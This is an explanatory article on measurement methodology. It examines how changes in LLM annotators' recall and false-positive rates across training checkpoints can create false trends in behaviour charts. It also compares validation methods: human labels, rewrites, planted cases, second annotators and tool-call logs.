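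The main comparison used 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and prompting method. This balance makes the results easier to interpret than Anwar and colleagues' accuracy figures, because J equals twice the accuracy minus 1 and a difference in accuracy can't come from a difference in how common harm is.

When requests kept their original wording, HarmBench's own judge was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% accurate on Gemma-27B's, so J was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. Averaged over judges and prompting methods, smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge.

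Part of the 13-point gap could easily be due to chance. The balanced set has 20 combinations with about 137 answers each on average, which gives the gap a standard error of about 6 points. This pair was also chosen as an illustration from many possible ones.

But suppose the gap is real and the same change in J occurred between two checkpoints, with a behaviour present in 30% of the traces at both. If recall alone had improved by 26 points, the chart would show a false rise of 7.8 points. If the false-positive rate alone had fallen by 26 points, the chart would show a false fall of 18.2 points. J rises by the same amount in both cases, so knowing that the annotator's accuracy changed doesn't tell us whether the false trend goes up or down.

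The four judges' overall accuracy probably doesn't generalise. People labelled only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. This removed most of the easy cases, so the four judges would almost certainly score higher on a complete sample. The filtering could also have affected the gap between models if StrongREJECT made different kinds of mistakes on each.

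Checkpoints from one run would probably show smaller gaps, a caveat that also applies to Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen. But a warning about validation still applies to them. The paper notes that earlier tests had found high agreement between such judges and human raters, but those tests gave little indication of how the judges would perform on text from another source.

### Wrong conclusions in social science

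Social scientists use language models to label large numbers of texts and then test whether one group of texts differs from another. A chart with two checkpoints makes the same kind of comparison. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the labels lead to a wrong conclusion. (Their "hacking" refers to misleading results from the choice of model, prompt and settings, and has nothing to do with loopholes in a reward.)

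Researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and wrote 2,361 hypotheses to test with them, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 language models, 13 million labels in all. Labels from the strongest models, which had 70 billion parameters or more, led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for half.

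The risk differed greatly between tasks. It was about 5% for detecting humour but exceeded 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts. Characteristics of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation in risk, the model's labelling performance for 8%, and the prompt for less than 1%. The risk was also unrelated to how well human labellers agreed, so a measured trend in a behaviour that people find easy to label isn't necessarily reliable.

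Not all of these mistaken conclusions come from labeling error that differs between groups, because constant error alone can hide a real effect. Missing a real effect was the most common mistake, occurring in 31 to 59% of cases depending on model size. Even when the models' labels correctly showed an effect, its estimated size was often wrong.

If two groups have the same true rate and the annotator's error is the same in both, their annotated rates should differ significantly in only about 5% of tests. Baumann and colleagues found a false positive rate of 30 to 40% when they combined human and model labels without correction. Some of these false positives were probably real but small differences that the human labels had just failed to detect, since mistakes were most frequent, at nearly 70%, when the p-value was close to 0.05. Still, a rate six to eight times the expected one is hard to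 explain unless the annotators' error often differed between groups.

Wrong conclusions became rarer as true effects grew larger. In charts over training, the rise in verification that Zeng and colleagues reported, from almost nothing to half of all responses, is therefore far less vulnerable to annotation error than a drift of three or four points that barely reaches significance. Checkpoints attempt the same tasks, so differences in topic can't distort the annotations as they can with manifestos. But training can change the form of the writing much more than a change of party does.

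Today's annotators are stronger than the models in that study and would probably make fewer mistakes. But the share of wrong conclusions fell only from a half with the smallest models to just under a third with those over 70 billion parameters, so there is little reason to assume the problem has disappeared.

An older study, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), shows that even a small unequal error can matter. It used interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi neighbours talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews, and the researchers compared their labels with those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two Llama 2 models on 19 themes.

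The researchers calculated the annotation error for each interview and found that, for many themes, it varied with characteristics such as refugee status, education and gender. For example, the sociologists labeled low educational ambition for the child significantly more often among refugees than among hosts, while ChatGPT labeled it slightly less often, a difference that was not significant. After adjustment for the other characteristics, ChatGPT's average error on this theme differed between refugees and hosts by only 1.6 percentage points (standard error 0.7).

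A gap in average error directly measures the false part of a trend, Δp − Δθ. Here the gap was enough to reverse the sign because the true difference was so small. The reversal was not apparent from ChatGPT's overall agreement with the sociologists, which was about 91% of labels across the themes.

The same labels also distorted comparisons between themes. Secular aspirations came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones according to the sociologists, but about 3 times as often according to ChatGPT. A reader who compares the heights of two lines in a behaviour chart, for example to conclude that a model verifies more than it backtracks, could be misled in the same way even if both slopes are correct.

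These models are far out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current annotators. The setting was also unusually difficult because some interviews took place in Rohingya and were written down in Bengali, and the models then read machine translations into English. If the refugees' words went through more translation than their neighbours', that could explain part of the difference in error. Language drift between checkpoints could affect annotation error in a similar way.

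## How can a change in annotation error be detected?

The most direct test is to compare the annotator with human labels at several checkpoints, but no study seems to have done this yet. This takes a lot of reading, so researchers also use quicker tests, in which they rewrite traces, plant known cases in them, or compare one annotator with another. These tests can show that something is wrong, but each can miss a large change in error.

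### Human labels at several checkpoints

Researchers draw traces at random from the first and last checkpoints, and preferably from one or two in between, because error can rise and then fall. They shuffle the traces and remove anything that reveals the checkpoint or the annotator's label. People then label each trace using the same written definition the annotator used.

Shuffling matters because people's standards drift. Someone who labels the early traces in the first week and the late ones in the third may become stricter in between, which would look like a rise in the annotator's false-positive rate. Hiding the checkpoint helps keep labellers from finding more verification in late traces just because they expect it there, but they can sometimes guess the checkpoint, since a very long trace in two languages probably comes from late in the run.

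The cost depends mainly on recall, because only traces that contain the behaviour provide information about it. Suppose recall is 90% at one checkpoint and 80% at another, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of traces containing the behaviour that they need from each checkpoint is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 196

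If 10% of traces contain the behaviour, people have to label about 2,000 random traces per checkpoint to find 200 that contain it. At three minutes per trace, labelling two checkpoints would take 200 hours. If half of the traces contain it, 400 per checkpoint are enough.

The same calculation applies to medical tests. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, which covers tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, gives the sample sizes needed to estimate a single recall to within about five points. If recall is 90%, a study needs 158 people with the deficiency, so it has to test 1,580 people in a population where 10% have it. If recall is 80%, it has to test 2,640 people in the same population.

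The false-positive rate takes far fewer labels to check. The same 2,000 traces include about 1,800 that lack the behaviour, enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to just over 7%. For a rare behaviour, false positives also matter more. With only 400 labels per checkpoint, a team could still detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to about 10.5%, enough to create a false rise of five points on the chart.

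**Sampling marked and unmarked traces.** Researchers can also choose how many marked and how many unmarked traces to label, as long as they weight the results to represent the full set. Suppose the annotator has marked 1,250 of the 10,000 traces from one checkpoint. People label 300 of the marked traces and find the behaviour in 192, then label 700 of the unmarked traces and find it in 16.

| | Labelled sample | Weighted to all 10,000 traces |
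|---|---|---|
| Marked, contain the behaviour | 192 | 800 |
| Marked, lack it | 108 | 450 |
| Unmarked, contain it | 16 | 200 |
| Unmarked, lack it | 684 | 8,550 |
| Recall | 92% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 13.6% | 5% |

The unweighted figures are wrong because marked traces make up 30% of the sample but only 12.5% of the full set. If researchers sampled marked traces in different proportions at different checkpoints and forgot to weight the results, they could find a change in error that never happened.

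After weighting, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.7 points for the false-positive rate but ±8 points for recall. Each missed behaviour that people find among the unmarked traces represents 12.5 traces in the full set. If they had found 12 instead of 16, estimated recall would have been 84%, and if they had found 20, it would have been 76%.

In this example, labeling equal numbers of marked and unmarked traces requires about a sixth as many labels as random sampling to detect a change in the false-positive rate, but more labels to detect a change in recall. Detecting the fall in recall from 90% to 80% would take about 2,800 labels per checkpoint instead of 2,000, because half of them would go to marked traces, which contain no misses. The best split for recall puts about nine in ten labels on unmarked traces and still needs about 1,700 labels per checkpoint.

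Researchers have to check the unmarked traces too. Without them, recall appears to be 100% at every checkpoint, and precision shows little sign of the problem, as in the case of the hidden rise.

A small sample of unmarked traces may not be enough either. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns that medical corrections for patients whose results were not verified become unreliable when a study has found few false negatives. In its example, only 97 of the 6,745 people who tested negative (under 2%) had their result verified. It suggests planning to verify a random sample of negative results large enough to contain an adequate number of false negatives.

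If the confidence interval for the change in recall or in the false-positive rate excludes zero, the annotator's error has changed relative to the human labels. Researchers can then put the change into the earlier equation for Δp to estimate how much of the trend it explains, and the human labels can also help correct the estimates. If the interval includes zero, they should still report it, because an interval from −15 to +5 points, for example, is compatible with a large loss of recall. To calculate the intervals, they should resample whole tasks, since repeated attempts at the same task tend to be similar.

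The main weakness of this test is that human error can also change across checkpoints. If a tired reader misses a silent check on the eighth page of a trace from a late checkpoint and the annotator finds it, the comparison counts the annotator's correct mark as a false positive. Two people should therefore label some of the same traces from each checkpoint so that researchers can see whether their agreement falls.

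The labelling method also has to stay the same. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram, the standard test for a blocked artery in the lung. Doctors judged the other 74 by whether signs of a blockage appeared later. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that this kind of mismatch can bias results in either direction. A similar mismatch would arise if people read early English traces directly but read late mixed-language traces in translation.

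### Rewriting the same trace

A second test changes the style of a trace while keeping the behaviour, for example by translating, shortening, padding or reformatting it. The annotator labels both versions. Because the true rate is the same in the originals and the rewrites, the equation for Δp loses its first term:

Δp = θ·ΔSe + (1 − θ)·Δf

where Δ means the rewrites minus the originals. Any difference in the annotated rate beyond chance must come from annotation error, so researchers don't need to know which traces contain the behaviour. Each trace also serves as its own comparison, which removes the noise from some traces being harder to label than others.

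In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that generates such tests for judge models. Some of its rewrites only add blank lines, spaces or indentation. Others paraphrase the text, expand it, or reverse its meaning so that the correct label changes. The team tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on student essays (PERSUADE) and two sets of responses to harmful requests (HarmBench and FORTRESS). The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected label.

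| What the judge read | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three layout changes | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Expanded text | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Reversed meaning | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes hurt reliability more than changes at the level of meaning. This holds for PERSUADE and HarmBench, where judges did worse on every formatting change than on paraphrases, but the reverse holds on FORTRESS. Each test has only about ten items, so one item moves a judge's score by about ten points.

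This kind of test needs a control, as the row for identical copies shows. On PERSUADE, judges matched the expected score for only 37.5% of unchanged essays, so their poor results after a layout change can't be attributed to the layout. Researchers who rewrite traces should also have the annotator label an unchanged copy of each original, then compare how often the label flips for the copies and for the rewrites.

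Counting flips in each direction separately is also important. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 3,822 short responses about pairs of people and asked judges which person, if either, each response supported. They then added typos to about 30% of the words. The table counts how often a judge switched from choosing neither person to choosing one, and how often it switched from choosing one to choosing neither.

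| Judge | Neither → one person | One person → neither | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | +2.4 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | +0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | +0.2 points |

The net change is the false trend a chart would show if the typos had first appeared between two checkpoints. For GPT-5.4 the flips nearly cancel out, but only because it had originally chosen a person in about half of the responses. If it had originally chosen a person in 5% of them, the same chances of flipping would have raised the rate by about 1.4 points. Researchers therefore need to run the test on traces in which the behaviour is about as common as it is on their chart, or reweight the flips to match.

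Testing one feature at a time can also underestimate the problem, because a trace from late in training may be longer, more multilingual and differently formatted all at once. When Ryu and colleagues combined typos with informal spelling and missing punctuation, Qwen3-8B's flips towards choosing a person rose from 112 to 178, while GPT-5.4's stayed about the same. They didn't have people check that the noisy responses kept their meaning, so some flips may have been reasonable because the text had become unclear.

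#### Padding

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used a padding probe to test whether harmless extra text sways judges that compare two answers. On 419 pairs of answers, their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for several stronger MiniMax models, which were less sensitive to padding but not immune.

The probe tests a choice between two answers, but it is easy to adapt to labelling a behaviour. Researchers could take 20-step traces that lack the behaviour and pad them to 100 steps with ordinary working from other traces that also lack it. If false marks accumulate with length, as in the earlier formula, the false-positive rate should rise. The padding has to fit the original trace, because an abrupt switch to a different problem could look like backtracking.

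The effect of padding may depend on the language. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) padded answers with repeated sentences and found that a small Qwen judge preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. This is weak evidence because KC used only ten original answers per language, but it is another reason to test combinations of features.

#### When the rewriter changes the behaviour

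Language models usually do the rewriting, and they can change things they were instructed to preserve. A model that shortens a trace may delete both the phrase "let me check this" and the check itself. A model that lengthens one may add a check, because checking is a natural way to fill space. If the annotator's label then changes, the change is correct, so the test can't count it as an annotation error.

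Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *RATE*, a study of reward models, which score responses. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a response, it also fixed typos, so any difference in score reflected both changes. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the response again to restore the original sentiment, then compared the two rewrites. Both had the typos fixed, so the effect of fixing them cancelled out.

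To test the effect of length, a model would shorten a long trace and then expand the short version. Researchers would compare the annotator's labels for the two rewrites and ignore the original. This removes the effect of the rewriter's general style if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of length.

Neither assumption is safe for behaviour labels. Shortening a trace tends to remove checks and lengthening it tends to add them, whereas the method assumes that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction. Rewriting twice can cancel the effect of a tidier writing style, but it can't restore a deleted check. Labels are also yes or no, so a change in wording may change the label only when the trace is already borderline.

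So someone still has to confirm that the rewrite preserved the behaviour. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how models respond to reworded benchmark questions, had people judge whether each change had removed information needed for the original answer. GPT-5 then applied the same test to 2,400 rewrites and found only five failures. A language model's approval is less reassuring for behaviours, because if the model overlooks silent checks as the annotator does, it will approve a rewrite that deletes one. People should therefore compare a sample of the pairs without seeing the annotator's labels.

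A safer approach is to rewrite only the text around the sentences that contain the behaviour. Researchers can also use a script to change the layout, which can't delete a check by accident. But neither approach tests how the annotator handles new wording for the behaviour itself.

Even a clean result shows only that a feature can change the labels. The feature's effect on a real chart also depends on how much the feature changed during training.

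### Planting known cases

A third test adds or removes the behaviour. Researchers take from each checkpoint traces that contain no check, insert one, and record how often the annotator marks the edited traces as containing a check. They also delete the only check from other traces and record how often the annotator marks those anyway. The first result estimates recall and the second estimates the false-positive rate, both for edited traces only.

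Planting the behaviour in traces makes testing recall much less work. Researchers need 200 traces with the behaviour per checkpoint, and every planted trace has it, whereas 2,000 random traces would contain only a few. People still have to confirm that each trace lacked the behaviour before the edit, or the annotator may mark it for something other than the planted behaviour.

The planted text determines what the test measures. If researchers insert the same sentence into early and late traces and the annotator finds it less often in the late ones, the surrounding text must be responsible, perhaps because it is longer or harder to read. If they instead write each sentence in the style of its checkpoint, the result also reflects the change in wording.

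In tool-use traces, a realistic plant may require several connected edits. For the median function in the opening example, researchers could add a call that runs the function on a list of numbers, the result it returns, and a remark about that result. A list of odd length would work, because the function handles it correctly. If the list were 1, 2, 3, 4 and the remark said the answer should be 2.5, the model in the trace would have found its bug, and submitting the same code afterwards would make no sense. KC proposes simpler edits that a script can make, such as changing a tool's arguments, inserting a call to a nonexistent tool, or repeating steps as padding, but reports results only for ordinary text.

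Dev and colleagues used language models for more complex edits. One model planned changes to a transcript of an AI agent's work, and another carried them out, to introduce or remove violations of a rubric. People had to repair 14 of the 16 transcripts in which the models had tried to introduce a violation, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered, but only 2 of the 16 in which they had tried to remove violations. Planting harmless behaviours such as verification should be easier, but the number of repairs is a reason to read automatic edits before using them.

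The two judges had the same overall accuracy, 81%, but differed in how often they made each kind of error. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 clean transcripts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. With so few transcripts, these differences could easily be chance, and a comparison between checkpoints would need more than ten times as many.

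The greatest risk with planted cases is that they are easier to find than natural ones. In the earlier example of stated and silent checks, researchers who planted only stated checks would measure 90% recall at both checkpoints and miss the entire fall in average recall. A drop in recall on identical planted cases is good evidence of a problem, but steady recall is little evidence against one unless the planted cases resemble the behaviours the model produces at each checkpoint.

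### Comparing two annotators

The cheapest test is to run a second annotator on the same traces. Many researchers would take a growing gap between the two lines as proof that one annotator's error has changed, but it doesn't have to be. Subtracting p = f + J·θ for annotator B from the same equation for annotator A gives:

p_A − p_B = (f_A − f_B) + (J_A − J_B)·θ

If the annotators have different values of J, the gap between their measured rates changes whenever the true rate does, even if their error rates are constant. Suppose both have a false-positive rate of 5%, but J is 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B. When the true rate rises from 10% to 40%, A's measured rate rises from 12.5% to 35% and B's from 11% to 29%. The gap grows from 1.5 points to 6.

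A better check is to plot one annotator's rate against the other's, with one point per checkpoint. If all the error rates are constant, the points lie on a straight line with slope J_A / J_B, apart from sampling noise. A clear departure from the line means that at least one annotator's error has changed. If both annotators are better than chance, a rise in one's rate while the other's falls means the same thing. Neither result shows which annotator's error changed.

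Steady agreement is much less informative, partly because one overall figure can hide large changes. The 94% agreement between GPT-5 and GPT-4o in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* includes steps that both models labelled "others", a label they also had to use when unsure. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 steps with the same 94% agreement about backtracking.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
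|---|---|---|
| Both mark backtracking | 40 | 40 |
| Only annotator A marks it | 60 | 0 |
| Only annotator B marks it | 0 | 60 |
| Neither marks it | 900 | 900 |
| Agreement | 94% | 94% |
| A's annotated rate | 10% | 4% |
| B's annotated rate | 4% | 10% |

A's chart would show backtracking falling by more than half, and B's would show it more than doubling. The four counts would show this disagreement, so researchers should report them for each behaviour at each checkpoint instead of a single agreement figure. GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably don't disagree in this way, but the published 94% agreement doesn't rule it out. That figure was also measured on steps written by one finished model, so it provides no evidence about change during training.

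#### Shared mistakes

Two annotators can also agree because they make the same mistakes, for instance if both rely on words such as "wait" to recognise backtracking.

Such overlap is common among language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing annotators from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

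More annotators don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth, if their errors have an average correlation of ρ, is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of those. Some of these 29 answers may be defensible, since Kohli chose many questions that people disagree about, but borderline cases are common in behaviour labelling too.

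Running the same annotator several times adds even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model. Replacing a single verdict with a majority vote of five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A second annotator is more informative if its errors differ from the first's. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A small model or a keyword search may therefore reveal errors that a second leading model would share with the first. It will also raise more false alarms, because its own error may change more as the traces change.

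#### Choosing traces for people to read

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which mistakes judges share. A second annotator can help people build such a set with less labelling by flagging traces where misses are likely. Suppose the main annotator misses 20 behaviours among 875 unmarked traces, and a second annotator with a deliberately lenient prompt flags 100 of the 875, including 16 of the 20 misses. People can then label a large share of the flagged traces and a smaller share of the rest, weighting the results as before.

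If the second annotator also finds four in five misses at the checkpoint with 90% recall, the number of labels needed to detect the fall to 80% drops from about 2,000 per checkpoint to about 900. At the later checkpoint, the best split is roughly 130 marked traces, 310 that only the second annotator flagged, and 480 that neither did. People need to label the last group because it contains the misses common to both annotators. They would expect to find only two or three of these misses, so a real study should label more traces from this group than the calculation suggests.

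## What can tool-call logs settle without an annotator?

A tool call works only if a program can recognise it, and the same program can record it. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs in which the model wrote its code between two fixed tags. At the closing tag, the system paused the model, ran the code in a sandbox (an isolated place to run programs) and inserted the output or error message into the trace. A script can therefore determine whether a trace contains a call, where the call starts, how long the code is, whether it failed, and whether a later call succeeded. These measurements need no annotator, so annotation error can't affect them.

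A log of failure types can reveal a change that doesn't show in the success rate. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) trained a model that acts on images and logged the type of every failure. In rounds 11 to 20, fewer than 5 of every 100 test episodes had runtime errors. The number rose sharply from round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32. The success rate still kept climbing until round 26, so until then only the failure log showed that something had gone wrong.

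### Counts from three training projects

Three papers from 2025 track models' code use during training on competition mathematics. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after it had learned from example traces containing code. *TORL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) started from base models that had not been trained on such examples. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Prompt-Hint had first learned from traces that began with a general suggestion to use code, and Hint-Engineering from traces with hints at chosen points, such as a reminder not to recheck Python's arithmetic by hand.

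| Measure | Training run | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses containing code | *ReTool* | rose to nearly 98% |
| | *TORL* | 40% → 80% in the first 100 steps |
| | Hint-Engineering | 86% → above 95% |
| Code snippets per response | Hint-Engineering | 4.4 → about 3.5 |
| | Prompt-Hint | 1.9 → about 2.7 |
| Lines of code per response | *ReTool* | nearly five times as many |
| Correct snippets on the test set | *ReTool* | 1,000 → 5,000 |
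| Snippets that run without error | *TORL* | rose throughout |
| | Prompt-Hint | stable at about 78% |
| Response length | *ReTool* | 10,000 → 6,000 tokens |

Even exact counts can mislead when they are divided by a quantity that changes during training. Feng and colleagues also measured how early the model starts writing code, by dividing the position where the code starts by the length of the response. This fraction fell over training. Responses also became 40% shorter, so the starting position must have fallen by an even larger percentage than the fraction did, and the finding that code starts earlier looks solid. If responses had grown instead, the fraction could have fallen even if the code started in the same place.

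Their pass rate is harder to interpret. Throughout training, the last snippet ran without error in nearly 100% of correct responses and in a declining share of incorrect ones. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that whether code runs affects the final result. But accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 41% to 67% over the same training, so the remaining incorrect responses probably came from harder problems, which may also need code that is harder to write. The share could have declined even if the model's coding on each problem had stayed the same.

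Whether a call fails also depends partly on the sandbox. In one *ReTool* trace, a call failed because a function named "greedy" was not defined, and the model wrote that the functions had to be in the same scope. The model had apparently defined the function in an earlier snippet. Li, Tang and colleagues used a sandbox that keeps functions from one snippet to the next, so the same call would probably have run there. Comparing failure rates between papers is therefore risky, and so is changing the sandbox partway through a run.

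### What the code did and what it was for

A tool-call log can show that a model ran 12 lines of code after writing an answer, but not whether the model was checking that answer. Every paper that claims a model was checking its answer goes beyond what the log records.

In *ReTool*, Feng and colleagues used another language model, Doubao-1.5-pro, to classify the main purpose of each code snippet from its context. They drew word clouds of the purposes that appeared more than once, before and after training. Calculation and verification were the most common, and purposes were more diverse after training. They describe this greater diversity as evidence of metacognitive development.

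The larger number of snippets could explain some of that diversity. A purpose that accounts for one snippet in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of appearing at least twice among 1,000 snippets, but a 96% chance among 5,000. If Feng and colleagues classified all the snippets, rare purposes would have entered the second word cloud even with no change in the mix. Classifying equal numbers of snippets would remove this problem, but it would not correct for any change in Doubao's errors.

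Li, Tang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to label code as verification or calculation. Under their prompt, code is verification if it confirms a result the model has already reached in its reasoning, and calculation if the result is new. DeepSeek-V3 therefore has to search everything before the snippet for an earlier statement of the result. They applied this to two finished 32-billion-parameter models, so the labels don't form a trend. They report the share of verification in the Prompt-Hint model's code as 68.2% in one passage and 82.4% in another, without explaining the difference.

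*R1-CODE-INTERPRETER* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of traces in which the model checks its own answer with code increased substantially after GRPO training. GPT-4o identified these checks by reading the current and preceding turns and deciding whether the code tried to validate an earlier answer. The same figure shows how many times the model ran code per answer, usually fewer than four. That count comes straight from the log, but the finding that self-checking rose depends on GPT-4o making similar errors before and after training.

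In one printed trace, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first program times out after 60 seconds, its second finds a sequence of moves, and its third replays the moves and prints "Correct". A script can count three calls and one timeout. It could also recognise the third call as a check because the function's name begins with "verify", but this keyword search would miss a check that solved the puzzle again by another method.

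Other conclusions depend on a judgement built into the measure. *TORL* reports that the model learned to write ineffective code less often, based partly on a rise in the share of its code that came before the final answer. This measure treats code that checks an answer already given as ineffective, so someone interested in verification could read the same result as a decline in checking. Similarly, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model's tool-call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training. The rise is a plain count, but calling it overuse depends on an estimate of how many calls a correct answer needs, and that estimate may leave out calls that only confirm an answer.

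*LEGO-RL* used a script with fixed rules to sort a coding model's failed attempts at the same 500 tasks at 26 points in training. Between the first and last points, attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0%, while attempts that used up their budget repeating themselves without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. The paper warns that the wrong-file category is more reliable, because the script reads it from the model's actions but has to infer a lack of progress from repetition.

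### Testing an annotator against the log

A log can also help test the annotator. Researchers choose an event that a script can find and that matches one of the annotator's labels, such as "repairs failing code". A simple rule could require three things:

1. A call returns an error.
2. A later call in the same trace contains an edited version of the same code, for example one that keeps at least half of its lines but isn't identical.
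3. The edited call runs without an error.

The rule excludes a call that fails because of a brief network fault and succeeds unchanged on the second try. It would include the "greedy" repair if the new code kept enough of the old. The block-stacking trace is borderline because the model replaced one search method with another but may have kept much of the surrounding code. Researchers should set the threshold before they look at the annotator's labels, or they could choose one that gives the result they expect.

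For each checkpoint, they then take every trace that contains the event and calculate the share that the annotator marked. In this invented example, each checkpoint has 2,000 traces.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a logged repair (marked) | 400 (360) | 600 (420) |
| Traces without one (marked) | 1,600 (80) | 1,400 (70) |
| Rate of logged repairs | 20% | 30% |
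| Annotated rate | 22% | 24.5% |
| Recall on logged repairs | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The annotator's chart shows repairs rising by 2.5 points, but they actually rose by 10. The equation for Δp attributes +7.5 points to the real change and −5 to the fall in recall, both of which can be measured without anyone reading a trace. With this many traces, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in recall runs from about 15 to 25 points, or somewhat wider if many traces are attempts at the same task.

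A script can calculate from the log the true rate of repairs that come with an error message, so this behaviour doesn't need an annotator. Comparing the annotator with the script is still useful, because it can warn of problems in labels that no script can check. If the annotator has become worse at finding these repairs, people need to check its labels for backtracking and verification in the same traces.

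Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent, so every label was known in advance. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 of the clean ones. Another judge, which saw only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of faults of four types that left the reply unchanged, although it had no way of detecting them. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of matching clean runs that a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. For both judges, this left almost nothing.

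If an annotator marked more and more traces regardless of their content, its recall on logged repairs would appear to rise. Researchers can detect this by checking whether it also marks a growing share of the traces without a repair. They can also ask the annotator to name the call it considers repaired, so that a mark prompted by an unrelated remark doesn't count as a success just because the trace contains a repair.

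The log may also help explain a fall in recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human review of an agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge found well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed, and its recall fell steadily as problems involved more turns of the conversation. Recall of repairs could fall in the same way if the working version comes several calls after the error.

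Suppose the annotator marks 95% of repairs made in the next call and 45% of those made later, at both checkpoints. If 360 of the 400 repairs at the early checkpoint come in the next call, but only 300 of the 600 at the late checkpoint do, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.70, as in the table, even though the annotator is no worse at either kind of repair. Researchers would then know to concentrate on repairs spread over several calls, perhaps by changing the prompt and relabelling every checkpoint.

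### When the log misleads

Recall on logged repairs may be very different from recall on behaviours in prose. The interpreter's error messages keep much the same form at every checkpoint, however terse or multilingual the model's own writing becomes, so they give the annotator a stable cue that an abandoned line of algebra lacks. Recall on logged repairs could therefore stay at 0.90 while recall on backtracking in prose fell sharply, so a steady result for repairs is only weak evidence that recall on backtracking is steady too. Researchers also can't use a fall to 0.70 on repairs to correct the measured trend in backtracking, because the fall in prose could be larger or smaller.

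Deleting the interpreter's messages from the copy the annotator reads makes the test harder. The log still shows which traces contain a repair, but the annotator has to recognise each repair from the model's remarks and the changes in its code. The test still covers only repairs to code.

A successful call after a failed one may not be a deliberate repair either. *When to Intervene?* examined 725 errors from which computer-using agents recovered. In 172 of them, the agent neither acknowledged the error nor made a targeted correction. Requiring the successful call to run an edited version of the same code should exclude many such cases. But if the annotator's definition requires the model to acknowledge the error, some of the annotator's apparent misses will be correct.

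What the rule measures can change during training. Python code can catch its own errors, so that a failed step triggers an alternative and the call finishes normally. Suppose 200 of the 600 late traces with repairs instead handle the error inside a single call. The script now finds 400 repairs, the same as at the early checkpoint, so it shows no trend. If the annotator marks 140 of the 200, its false-positive rate measured against the script appears to rise from 5% to 13%. The definition of repairing code has to specify whether handling an error in advance counts, because that determines whether these marks are mistakes.

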